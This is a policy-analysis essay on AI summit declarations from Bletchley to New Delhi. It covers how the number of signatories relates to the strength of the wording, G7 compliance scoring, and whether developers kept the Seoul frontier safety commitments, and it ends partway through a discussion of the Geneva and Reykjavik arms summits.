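India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, brought both absentees back. The organisers released the New Delhi Declaration on Saturday 21 February 2026, a day late, to give more governments time to sign. It had 88 signatories at its release. The Indian embassy's later list has 89: 87 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The list includes the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later count of 91 countries and organisations.

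Governments that disagree about so much could sign together because the declaration asks little of them. It deals mainly with initiatives that a country can join or ignore:

- The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI promotes wider access to basic AI resources.
- The Global AI Impact Commons collects successful uses of AI for other countries to copy.
- The Trusted AI Commons offers testing tools and benchmarks, with a guidance note.
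- The International Network of AI for Science Institutions lets research bodies pool their capabilities.
- A platform on social empowerment helps countries exchange experience of AI adoption.
- Principles on retraining workers and a playbook on workforce development address skills.
- Principles on efficient AI and a playbook on infrastructure address energy use and resilience.

The governments "take note" of most of these initiatives and "recognize" the rest. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. Amba Kak's criticism that the declaration consisted of generic voluntary promises fairly describes the wording, although "promises" is too strong a word for initiatives that governments mostly just noted. Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) also reported criticism that the declaration was too generic to protect the public.

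During the summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told a session on American AI exports that "we totally reject global governance of AI". He argued that people would not gain from AI under "bureaucratic oversight and centralised control", according to ThePrint. His government could still sign the declaration without contradicting him. Participants promised to respect national sovereignty, and the text does not contain the words "governance", "diversity", "inclusive" or "sustainable", all of which appear in some form in the Paris statement.

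India may have chosen these words to suit Washington, or it may have preferred to write about access and economic growth. The only public drafts date from shortly before the summit. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated 10 February, matches the final text almost word for word. The Council sent the same wording to delegations three days later so that the European Commission could endorse it for the EU. Any bargaining over the main clauses had therefore finished at least 11 days before the release. The extra day brought in more signatures, but it cannot have caused the weak wording.

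### The best case for the American position

JD Vance's Paris speech, transcribed in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), contains most of the argument for the American view. Vance thought restricting AI at this stage would unfairly benefit the companies that already lead the industry, because start-ups, unlike large firms, often cannot employ lawyers to deal with complicated rules. His example was the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which small firms must spend heavily to obey or risk large fines. He said some had blocked European users instead.

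A supporter could add that international rules are especially hard to correct. If one country writes a bad rule, others can avoid the mistake, and its own voters can remove the people responsible. If 80 governments adopt the rule together, few places are left to try an alternative, and all 80 may need to agree to change it. This is a serious problem in AI because the science of testing is immature. Bengio's team reported in 2026 that testing had become less reliable, so a detailed global standard from 2023 could have committed governments to methods that no longer worked well.

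Openly refusing to sign a declaration also has some merit, because a government that signs one it does not intend to follow misleads its partners. The United States at least gave other governments accurate information about its policy when it refused to sign in Paris.

These arguments are much stronger against binding global rules than against the summit texts. The Bletchley signatories endorsed a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach and left each country free to regulate in its own way. None of the four declarations would have stopped a start-up from releasing a model. National rules also offer limited protection against an AI system that attacks computers in another country.

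American policy has been less absolute than Kratsios made it sound. Vance told the Paris audience that his country wanted partners and called for "international regulatory regimes" that encouraged AI instead of strangling it. In September 2026 the administration agreed to a channel with China for reporting AI incidents. It seems to object mainly to multilateral bodies and to rules that other governments could use against American companies. A host may therefore be more likely to get an American signature with a narrow arrangement on incidents than with a paragraph on governance.

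### Whether more signatories mean weaker wording

Political scientists describe this as a trade-off between breadth, the number of countries in an agreement, and depth, how far the agreement requires them to change what they would otherwise do. Because of this trade-off, cooperation in the model by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom goes deeper when the keenest governments start without the others.

A simplified example shows why the identity of the members matters more than their number. Suppose that five governments would accept rules on outside testing up to strengths of 9, 8, 7, 4 and 1 on a ten-point scale. If all five must agree, the rule can be no stronger than 1. If the most reluctant government leaves, the limit rises to 4, and if the next one also leaves, it rises to 7. A new member whose limit is 5 would make no difference to the original five. In general, with limits x₁ to xₙ, the strongest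 rule that everyone accepts is the smallest of them:

d = min(x₁, …, xₙ)

Adding a government can lower d but cannot raise it. If governments' limits were spread evenly and independently between 0 and 10, the average value of d for n governments would be 10/(n + 1), or about 0.8 for 11 governments, 0.3 for 29 and 0.1 for 89. Most of the drop occurs while the group is still small, so a host who wants a strong text has to invite only a few governments and choose ones that are like-minded.

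Counting words in the four declarations gives a crude measure of their content. The figures for "risk" include compounds such as "risk-based".

| Text | Signatories, including organisations | Uses of "risk" | Uses of "voluntary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 29 | 18 | 0 |
| Seoul leaders | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Paris 2025 | 58 to 61, by press counts | 1 | 1 |
| New Delhi | 89 on the embassy's list | 0 | 10 |

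Breadth of support alone does not explain the wording. The Seoul leaders' text had the fewest signatories, but the Bletchley Declaration contains far more about risk, even though nearly three times as many parties signed it, including China. The two declarations with the most signatories have the weakest language on safety, but they also came last, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the number of signatories and how much to timing.

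Texts from the same summit make a better comparison than texts from different summits, because the host and political circumstances are nearly the same. At Bletchley, the smaller group named in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) went further than the full meeting. This supports a trade-off between how many parties agree and how much they agree to, although Britain issued the text alone and did not have to negotiate each line with everyone.

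At Seoul, however, the text backed by more countries was more specific about severe risks. The leaders of ten countries and the EU did not mention these risks, but the next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU did. According to Transformer, the ministers agreed to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without adequate safeguards, and they hoped to develop proposals before the summit in France. Their text may have been more specific because ministers and their officials had more time for technical detail.

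The Seoul leaders' declaration and the Bletchley testing agreement involved the same ten countries and the EU. Testing was the main point of the Bletchley agreement but is absent from the Seoul declaration. The number of signatories cannot explain that difference, though the form of the document may, since a host can write more freely in its own name.

Changes of government explain some of what happened later. The United States was a leading supporter of safety testing under Biden but opposed much of the summit agenda under Trump. If the original Bletchley group had met in February 2025, it might not have been able to agree on the same declaration. The summits' changing subjects also affected how much space safety received.

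The host's preferences also matter, because the host writes the first draft. Transformer reported that Anne Bouverot, who led the preparations for the Paris summit, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". If French officials left those risks out of their first draft, other governments did not need to negotiate their removal. That would also explain why the Paris statement contained so little on safety even though the United States did not sign it.

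The trade-off also depends on whether every member must accept the same duties. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argued that the trade-off largely disappears if an agreement can set different obligations for different members. A country with no frontier developer could then promise to share incident reports, and one with several could promise to test models. The Paris declaration of November 2026 similarly gives governments and companies separate tasks. The New Delhi initiatives also let countries do different things but set no minimum for anyone.

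The texts give some support to the trade-off, but very little to the idea that a long list of signatories automatically produces a weak declaration. Governments at Bletchley named catastrophic harm even though China was present. The preferences of the host and of the most reluctant major power seem to have mattered more than the number of signatories.

### Whether vague wording became more precise

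Abbott and Snidal point out that officials can learn from a loose arrangement before they tighten it, which is a reasonable argument for vague language. If negotiators insist on precision too early, a hesitant government may leave and miss the later discussions.

Protection of the ozone layer followed this course. In the 1985 Vienna Convention, governments promised to take "appropriate measures" against harmful changes to the layer but set no limits on particular chemicals. Two years later they agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which set a timetable for cutting production and consumption. Negotiators could build on the general agreement because research had progressed and industry was developing substitutes. The Vienna Convention was also a treaty that required governments to meet regularly on the subject.

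The AI summits began in a similar way, with vague language becoming more precise. In the six months between Bletchley and Seoul, governments moved from a general statement about catastrophic harm to a plan for defining severe risks. Companies went from being encouraged to act to promising to publish safety frameworks.

Governments did not continue that work in the next two summit declarations. The proposals on severe-risk thresholds were due before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contains neither thresholds nor a plan for developing them. Its signatories commended the earlier summits for their work on safety and noted the commitments made there, without adding to them. The New Delhi declaration does not mention Bletchley or Seoul.

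One commitment in the Paris statement did lead to a definite result. Its signatories reaffirmed their support for the UN's scientific panel, which the General Assembly set up six months later. But they had taken this wording from the Global Digital Compact, so most of the credit for the panel belongs to the UN negotiations.

Precise language on safety returned in autumn 2026, when Norway and Finland asked for mandatory tests and agreed capability thresholds. The Paris declaration that November added promises by developers, but it also contained qualifiers. Both texts came from willing groups, and neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories. Both countries had stayed in the wider process by signing in New Delhi, but they did not then accept the stronger wording.

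A host who weakens a text to keep one government involved may lose the interest of others who came for a stronger result. After the Paris summit of 2025, some European officials told CSIS that they might ask for an end to the AI summits because the results were so thin. They preferred to focus on work at the UN and other existing bodies.

The best evidence on whether compromise weakened these declarations would be their complete drafting histories, with each amendment matched to the delegation that proposed it. These would show, for example, whether India's first draft contained a clause on severe risks that was removed as a compromise with another delegation, or whether India left it out from the start. The New Delhi draft of 10 February is labelled "revised", so at least one earlier version probably exists.

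The AI summit in Switzerland in June 2027 could provide a cleaner test. The Swiss government could publish its first draft and offer the same clause on testing to all participants and to a smaller willing group. Researchers could then compare what each group accepted, since the host, date and starting wording would be the same.

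## Whether governments and companies do what they signed

Few people have checked whether the signatories of AI summit documents act on them, so the best data on compliance comes from the G7, where researchers have scored leaders every year since 1996 on whether they kept their promises.

### How researchers score the G7

The G7 Research Group is a network of scholars, students and professionals based at the University of Toronto. Its volunteers list the commitments in each summit's documents, select some of them, and search public records and news reports for what each G7 member did in the following year. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) assesses 20 of the 148 commitments from the June 2025 summit, chosen to reflect the breadth and focus of the agenda.

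The analysts score each of the eight members (seven countries and the European Union) on each commitment. A member scores +1 if it fully complies, 0 if it partly complies or the work is still in progress, and −1 if it fails to comply or acts against the promise. The analysts average these scores and turn the average into a percentage:

percentage = 100 × (average + 1) / 2

If five of eight members score +1, two score 0 and one scores −1, the average is 4/8, or 0.5, and the percentage is 100 × (0.5 + 1)/2, or 75. If all eight only partly kept their promises, each would score 0 and the result would be 50 per cent.

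The average compliance score for the Kananaskis summit was +0.61, or 80 per cent, the lowest of the last five summits. The previous four scored 90 per cent for both 2021 and 2022, 96 for 2023 and 92 for 2024. For Kananaskis, the European Union scored highest at 95 per cent and Japan lowest at 65, while France and the United States both scored 73.

Members fully complied with their Kananaskis commitments in about two-thirds of cases, although their overall score was 80 per cent. That is still a good record for promises that no court can enforce. Of the 160 scores, one for each member on each commitment, 106 are +1 (full compliance), 45 are 0 and nine are −1.

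Two of the 20 commitments were mainly about AI, and neither concerned safety. Leaders promised to keep investing in programmes that help small businesses adopt AI, and to use AI to make energy systems more secure and affordable. Each commitment scored 88 per cent. Scott, in *G7 France*, counted a record 70 technology commitments at Kananaskis, about 47 of them on AI, so the Toronto analysts scored only a small fraction of what leaders promised on the subject. Over the long run, members have averaged 74 per cent on digital commitments, slightly below their 78 per cent average on all subjects, according to *G7 France*.

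The G7's main work on AI safety, the Hiroshima AI Process, depends on companies. Since February 2025, developers have been able to answer a long questionnaire on how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine large developers, found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had submitted reports by June 2026. Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, which are also based in G7 countries, had not.

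### Why a high score may prove little

Governments tend to promise things they already intend to do, an argument Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that states mostly comply with their agreements, but thought this was largely because most agreements require little. They proposed also looking at an agreement's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

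A shallow commitment can score higher on compliance than a deep one. A government that already plans to spend $100 million on AI for small businesses will score +1 if it promises at a summit to sustain that spending, even though the promise has changed nothing. If it instead promises $200 million and spends $150 million, it will score 0, although the summit may have produced an extra $50 million.

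The wording of the Kananaskis commitments makes this a practical concern:

| What leaders promised | Score |
|---|---|
| "Taking actions that support biological diversity and restore nature" | 100% |
| To promote investment in quantum science and technology | 100% |
| To sustain investment in AI adoption by small businesses | 88% |
| To "reiterate our commitment to peace and stability in the Middle East" | 81% |
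| To develop a roadmap, with criteria, for standards-based markets in critical minerals | 31% |

Almost any environmental programme counts as supporting biological diversity, but a commitment to a roadmap with criteria is met only if that roadmap exists, and no member scored +1 on it. The analysts also measure what governments do rather than whether it works, so the Middle East score of 81 per cent does not mean that the region is peaceful.

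The analysts chose which commitments to score and left out 128, and nobody knows whether governments did better or worse on those. If the analysts picked prominent promises, they may have favoured the ones leaders cared about most, which would raise the average score.

Researchers have tried to separate the effect of a promise from the choice to make it. Beth Simmons found in *International Law and State Behavior* (2000) that countries that had accepted Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's rules, which forbids most restrictions on payments for trade, were less likely to impose such restrictions than countries that had not. Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that these countries already differed from the others, and that accepting the rule had a much smaller effect once she allowed for this. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared countries that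 were similar before some of them accepted the rule, and still found an effect. They could all test this because many countries had accepted the rule, many had not, and the IMF had recorded their policies for years, whereas there is much less evidence of this kind for the AI summits.

### What happened to the Bletchley promise on testing

The best-known promise from the first AI summit is the safety testing agreement of 2 November 2023, which the leaders of ten countries and the EU made with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Sunak announced that they would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*.

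The written statement that the UK government published is more cautious. Participants agreed that developers and others must rigorously assess new models before and after release. Developers accepted a responsibility to devise and carry out safety tests. Governments recognised their growing role in seeing that outsiders also test models, and planned to invest in public testing, share results where appropriate and work towards common standards. The statement does not require a company to give a government its model before release, so a company could have refused access without breaching it.

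Britain made the most definite promise, to build an AI Safety Institute that could assess the models due in 2024. It set up the institute, but the institute was slow to get access to models. In spring 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had shared models with the institute before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter repeated these findings and added that Anthropic had just released Claude 3, then the most powerful public model. Companies and institutes keep many of their arrangements confidential, so Politico may have missed some access. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* concluded that the British institute's approach did not yet provide adequate assurance that AI systems were safe.

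Access improved later that year. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. By December, it and its British counterpart had published the results of joint pre-release tests of a new Claude model and OpenAI's o1. But companies could still decide case by case whether to give access. Time magazine reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without giving the British institute access beforehand.

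By 2026, testing before release had become more common in the United States. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. These allow the government to evaluate models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Reduced safeguards help testers because a model's refusals can obscure its dangerous capabilities. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that the new and older agreements together covered all five major American frontier developers. That count excludes Meta and Amazon, which both attended the Bletchley summit.

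According to IANS's *S. Korea Forges AI Security Alliance with OpenAI* (2026), South Korea's institute agreed in June 2026 to develop AI security evaluation methods with OpenAI, which already had partnerships with the United States, Britain and Japan. All four countries took part in the Bletchley statement. The Korean agreement covers assessment methods and the exchange of technical information, but the ministry's announcement did not mention early access to models.

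### Whether Bletchley caused the testing

Much of what governments now do matches the Bletchley statement, but some of it began earlier. In June 2023, five months before the summit, Sunak said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised Britain "early or priority access" to their models, according to DailyAI's *UK Secures Access to Models from OpenAI, DeepMind, and Anthropic* (2023). The approaching summit may have encouraged the companies to make this promise. Sunak had also set aside £100 million for an expert taskforce, which became the institute.

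The American agreements of 2026 have a more obvious cause. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) says they came a day after reports that the White House was considering an executive order on cybersecurity and a system for clearing new models before release. A developer that expects compulsory checks has good reason to volunteer for milder ones. The models' abilities had also alarmed governments. The Future of Life Institute describes how Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for them without human guidance.

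CAISI also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reported. The administration had refused to sign one summit's statement but was expanding testing, which another summit had endorsed, evidently for its own reasons.

The Bletchley summit's influence is easier to see in the creation of AI safety institutes than in the access to models they received. Britain presented its institute as its contribution to the agreement, and the United States announced its own the same week. By May 2024, Japan and Singapore had institutes too. When the US government wanted to test models in 2026, it already had a staffed agency and two earlier agreements to copy. But the summit's text was a chair's statement with hardly any duties, so the institutes are better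 evidence for the value of holding a summit than for the value of negotiating its text.

### What companies promised at Seoul

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are a better test of compliance because the companies promised a specific document by a specific date. According to AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

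The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced them. Companies also had to explain how they chose the thresholds, how they would keep risks below them, and what they would do if a model reached one. In the extreme, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". For example, a threshold might be the point at which a model could guide someone with basic training through making a biological weapon. A company that could not prevent that use would have to stop developing or deploying the model.

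Nine of the 16 original signatories were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu AI from China, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Four more joined later: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia. The UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that Britain added organisations to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

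METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models, has tracked which companies published safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) noted that three signatories already had detailed policies when they signed. By March 2025, METR (2025) counted 12 published policies, though xAI's was a draft. The total was also 12 in December 2025. The table combines these counts with the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* of companies that had not published a policy.

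| What the company had published by December 2025 | Number | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| A framework that already existed before the Seoul summit | 3 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| A first framework, published between the Seoul summit and March 2025 | 9 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| A narrower document | 2 | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on devices) |
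| No framework | 6 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that none of the three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, had published a framework, but added that the problem was not specific to China. It counted eight signatories in breach, evidently because it treated IBM's and Samsung's documents as failures.

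Governments did worse at keeping their promise from Seoul. Ministers agreed there to develop shared risk thresholds, but the Paris statement contained none, and companies have continued to set their own.

### What the frameworks contain

The companies promised to do more than publish a document. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares all 12 frameworks. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine contain conditions for halting a release, and eight contain conditions for halting development. Naver, Cohere and Nvidia published frameworks without capability thresholds, which were the main point of the commitment.

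Only six companies appear on all three of METR's lists: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. The first three had frameworks before the summit, so the Seoul commitments produced at most three new frameworks with all of these elements, although they may have improved the older ones.

When the Toronto method is applied to these results, the score depends on how compliance is defined. If publishing any framework counts as full compliance and the documents from IBM and Samsung count as partial compliance, 12 companies score +1, two score 0 and six score −1. The average is 0.3, or 65 per cent. If full compliance also requires all three elements, six companies score +1, eight score 0 and six score −1, and the average falls to 0, or 50 per cent.

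Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, used a much stricter standard in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8, with a median of 18. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most reserved the right to decide important matters later, with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate".

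These scores partly reflect the choice of standard, since the Seoul signatories never promised to manage risk as an airline does. They are also based on what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less in practice. But a company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Companies cannot easily claim that stronger commitments are impossible when their competitors have already made them.

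Vague wording makes compliance hard to judge, even for a reviewer with full access. If a framework commits a company to pause "as appropriate", a reviewer cannot show that the company should have paused on a given day. The Seoul signatories seem to have anticipated part of this problem, because they agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

### How companies used the gaps

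In 2025, some signatories published less about new models than their critics had expected. In August, a group of British lawmakers wrote to Google about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the company had released in March without a safety report. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), they wanted Google to define "deployment" as the moment the public can use a model, and to publish test results on a fixed timetable. Developers often call an early public release a "preview" or an "experiment", so they can argue that they have not yet deployed the model.

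OpenAI published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1 because, it said, this was "not a frontier model". The Seoul commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and OpenAI's o3 beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks, so its position was defensible under the text. But a company with one very capable model could use the same argument to exempt all its less capable models, including ones that millions of people use.

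Meta's safety documentation for Llama 4 was also brief, according to Fortune. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported that by September, OpenAI and Anthropic were putting more effort into their relationships with the government institutes. Testing by the institutes can be more rigorous than anything a company writes about itself, but outsiders learn less from it because the institutes publish only some of their results.

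### Pledges that companies later weakened

The Seoul signatories can revise their approaches as long as they explain the changes publicly. Revising a framework is therefore not in itself a breach, and some changes may improve it. But Stelling and colleagues found that companies had sometimes weakened commitments without a clear justification, which is harder to reconcile with the promise.

The most serious changes are to companies' pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped these pledges. Some had made a pause depend on what competitors were doing. The reviewers asked Anthropic in particular to reverse the changes it made in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026.

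A pause that depends on competitors is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments. Signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, with no exception for cases where a rival continues. A company could reply that it has only changed its thresholds, which the text allows. It could also argue that pausing on its own would give the lead to a less careful developer and leave the public no safer. That argument is reasonable, but the companies could equally have made it when they signed in May 2024.

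The reviewers' judgement deserves some caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several members of its panel share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add the safeguards they need. That may be a fair complaint about the grades, but it does not explain the missing framework, because the Seoul commitments contain no exemption for open-weight models.

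The institute's facts about who signed and published are easier to check than its grades. The table shows the position in June 2026.

| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments | Published a framework | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Yes | No | D− |
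| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | F |

xAI received a failing grade although it had signed and published, partly because the reviewers found no procedure that linked its thresholds to decisions about release. Mistral went on to sign the Paris declaration in November 2026. If it had still not published a framework by then, it was making new promises 21 months after it missed the deadline for an old one. No host appears to have made past compliance a condition for signing again.

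### Whether Seoul caused the frameworks

The first rival explanation for companies' compliance is that they already had similar policies. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs before the Seoul summit. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, points out that the summit commitments were modelled on these documents. For these three companies, the commitments mostly recorded what they were already doing, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would have predicted.

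Their argument works less well for the nine companies that published a first framework after the summit. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in the first eleven days of February 2025, and the Paris summit ended on the eleventh. Companies with different products and lawyers are unlikely to have finished at the same time by chance. Some might eventually have published a framework without the deadline, but it almost certainly affected when they did.

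Domestic law does not easily explain that timing. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, did not pass until September 2025. Companies knew the European rules were coming, and a framework helped them prepare, but those rules gave them no reason to publish that week.

Law explains what happened afterwards much better. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to Stelling and colleagues. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must give the European authorities a framework. The Future of Life Institute linked the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. Mistral has signed the European code, so it may have given regulators a framework that the public cannot see.

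The summit may still deserve some credit for those laws. California legislators may have been able to require companies to publish and follow a framework partly because a dozen companies had shown that it was possible. A voluntary promise would then have helped bring about a binding one, much as Stuart Russell hoped after New Delhi. But Californian and European officials could have learned that such frameworks were possible from Anthropic and OpenAI without a summit. Their drafting records would show which examples they used.

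Public incidents and commercial pressure explain some of the changes in the other direction. As models became more valuable, it became more expensive for one company to pause by itself. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed an option to slow or pause frontier development, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries stop at the same time under terms that others can verify. In effect, this makes the promise each company made separately at Seoul depend on what other developers do.

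In February 2025, The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found that most signatories had fallen short of the commitments, though its director, Tyler Johnston, called them "an extraordinary step forward", according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. Later evidence supports both judgments. The Seoul text led several companies to publish something by a fixed date, but it had much less influence on what they wrote and very little on whether they kept to it.

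### What would settle the question

Future promises need a date and a result that an outsider can recognise. "Developers will support independent evaluation where appropriate" has neither. A better version might read, "By 1 June 2027, each developer will publish the name of every outside body that tested its latest model before release, and how many days each had." A reporter could check in an afternoon whether each developer had done this, and a company that allowed no outside testing would have to say so.

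The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments without naming a reviewer, so METR, SaferAI, the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute each began checking compliance by its own standards. A company can therefore quote whichever result it prefers. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) sets out how a formal review could work. A reviewer would first list every commitment in a company's framework and could then grade each one, although grades for vague commitments would be open to dispute. Alternatively, the company could turn its commitments into controls, which are specific procedures that staff must follow and a reviewer can test. For example, a promise to protect a model's weights might become a rule that two named people must approve every copy.

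Even a perfect review would show only whether signatories complied. To find out whether signing made a difference, researchers need to compare how signatories and similar non-signatories changed over the same period:

effect = (change among signatories) − (change among non-signatories)

Among the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, three of the seven Seoul signatories had frameworks before the summit and five had them by June 2026, a rise of 29 percentage points. The two non-signatories, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had none at either time, so the estimated effect of signing is also 29 points. But both are Chinese, and the only Chinese signatory in the index, Z.ai, did not publish a framework either. The difference may therefore reflect where companies are based more than whether they signed.

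The Paris declaration of November 2026 allows a fairer comparison, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it while Google and Meta were missing from the early lists of signatories. All five are large American developers that face similar laws and compete for the same customers. Researchers could record now which of them have shutdown mechanisms and publish evaluation results in a standard format, then check again in a year. They could also compare Canada, which promised in Paris to offer secure channels for whistleblowers, with Australia, which has a similar legal system but was not on the early lists. If both countries have such channels by the end of 2027, or neither does, the signature probably mattered little.

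## How agendas and expectations affect the result

Hosts usually announce months ahead what they want a summit to produce. Supporters of negotiated texts think this helps, because officials work harder towards a result that their leader has promised. Critics reply that a host who has promised a result will accept almost any text to avoid ending the summit without one. Earlier summits offer evidence for both claims.

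### What a promise does to the host

Journalists can compare a public promise with the outcome, so a leader who fails to deliver it suffers politically. *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining* (Leventoğlu and Tarar, 2005) uses a formal model to show that a negotiator gains leverage from a public demand if voters would punish a retreat. But if both sides would suffer similarly for retreating, each makes demands that the other cannot meet, and both end up worse off than if neither had made public demands.

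Hosts have a different problem, because they tend to promise an agreement without fixing its terms. Suppose a host values a strong text at S and a weak one at W, and would suffer embarrassment F if the summit produced nothing. The host can have the weak text for certain, or hold out for the strong one with a chance p of getting it and a risk of ending with no text. Holding out makes sense only if

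p > (W + F) / (S + F)

Suppose a strong text is worth 10 to the host and a weak text is worth 2. A host who has promised nothing loses nothing if the attempt at a strong text fails, and so should hold out whenever the chance of success is above 20 per cent. If publicity raises the loss from failure to 10, the host needs a chance above 60 per cent. Even if the deadline also improved the odds from 30 to 50 per cent, a host who would have held out before would now settle for the weak text. An announced aim therefore leads to a stronger text only if it improves the odds a great deal or if failure does the host little harm.

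An agenda shared in advance lets officials prepare proposals and consult allies, but it also means they spend their time on what seemed important when the host chose the subjects.

### The Geneva joint statement of 1985

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first met in Geneva in November 1985, at the first American-Soviet summit in six years. The Reagan administration had resisted drafting a communiqué beforehand and tried to keep expectations low. Officials still negotiated a joint statement, and worked through the last night to finish it.

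Reagan and Gorbachev agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and that neither country would seek military superiority. They endorsed the principle of cutting nuclear arms by half, "appropriately applied", and the idea of an interim agreement on intermediate-range missiles. They also planned visits to each other's countries and asked experts to study centres for reducing the risk of nuclear war. In September 1987 the two governments agreed to set up those centres. In January 2022 the leaders of the five recognised nuclear powers repeated the sentence about nuclear war, 36 years after the two leaders approved it.

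The statement had less effect on the arms negotiations, which made little progress over the following ten months. The two sides had endorsed a 50 per cent cut without agreeing which weapons to count. In September 1986 Gorbachev wrote to Reagan to complain about the lack of progress and suggest a quick meeting in Iceland or London.

### Reykjavik, 1986

Both governments presented the Reykjavik meeting of 11 and 12 October 1986 as preparation for a full summit in Washington. The public announcement came less than two weeks before the first session, and the two sides set little formal agenda. The White House expected an exchange of views that might settle a date for Gorbachev's visit.

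Gorbachev arrived with a detailed proposal to halve long-range nuclear weapons and remove all American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles from Europe. In return, he wanted both countries to stay for at least ten more years in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and to test space-based defences only in laboratories during that time. This last condition targeted Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on shooting down missiles, partly from space.

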